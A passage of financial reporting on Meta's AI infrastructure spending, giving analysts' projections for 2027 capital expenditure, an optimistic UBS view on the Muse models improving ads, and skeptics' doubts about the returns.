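Meta gave no capital expenditure figure for 2027 in October either. Before the results, Melissa Otto of S&P Global reported that analysts expected industry-wide spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's spending grew at that rate from $140 billion, it would exceed $210 billion, close to the $215 billion that Deutsche Bank had considered possible in July.

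Stephen Ju of UBS thought Meta was about to benefit from three years of investment. He expected versions of the Muse models to improve ad targeting and recommendations, which could lift revenue in 2027 and 2028 above his forecasts. His argument depends less on the agent than Zuckerberg's does, because Meta already knows how to make money from better ads.

The skeptics questioned the returns on AI rather than its usefulness. Matthew Maley, a strategist at the brokerage Miller Tabak, told Reuters it was becoming evident that returns would take "a lot longer". Robert Pavlik, a portfolio manager, said investors feared "a bit of a money pit" because of more spending, negative cash flow and too little new revenue.

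Meta's profits so far partly support the skeptics. Excluding one-off charges, operating income was no higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first, although quarterly revenue had risen by about 15%. AI may well have brought in much of that extra revenue, but Meta's costs rose by at least as much.
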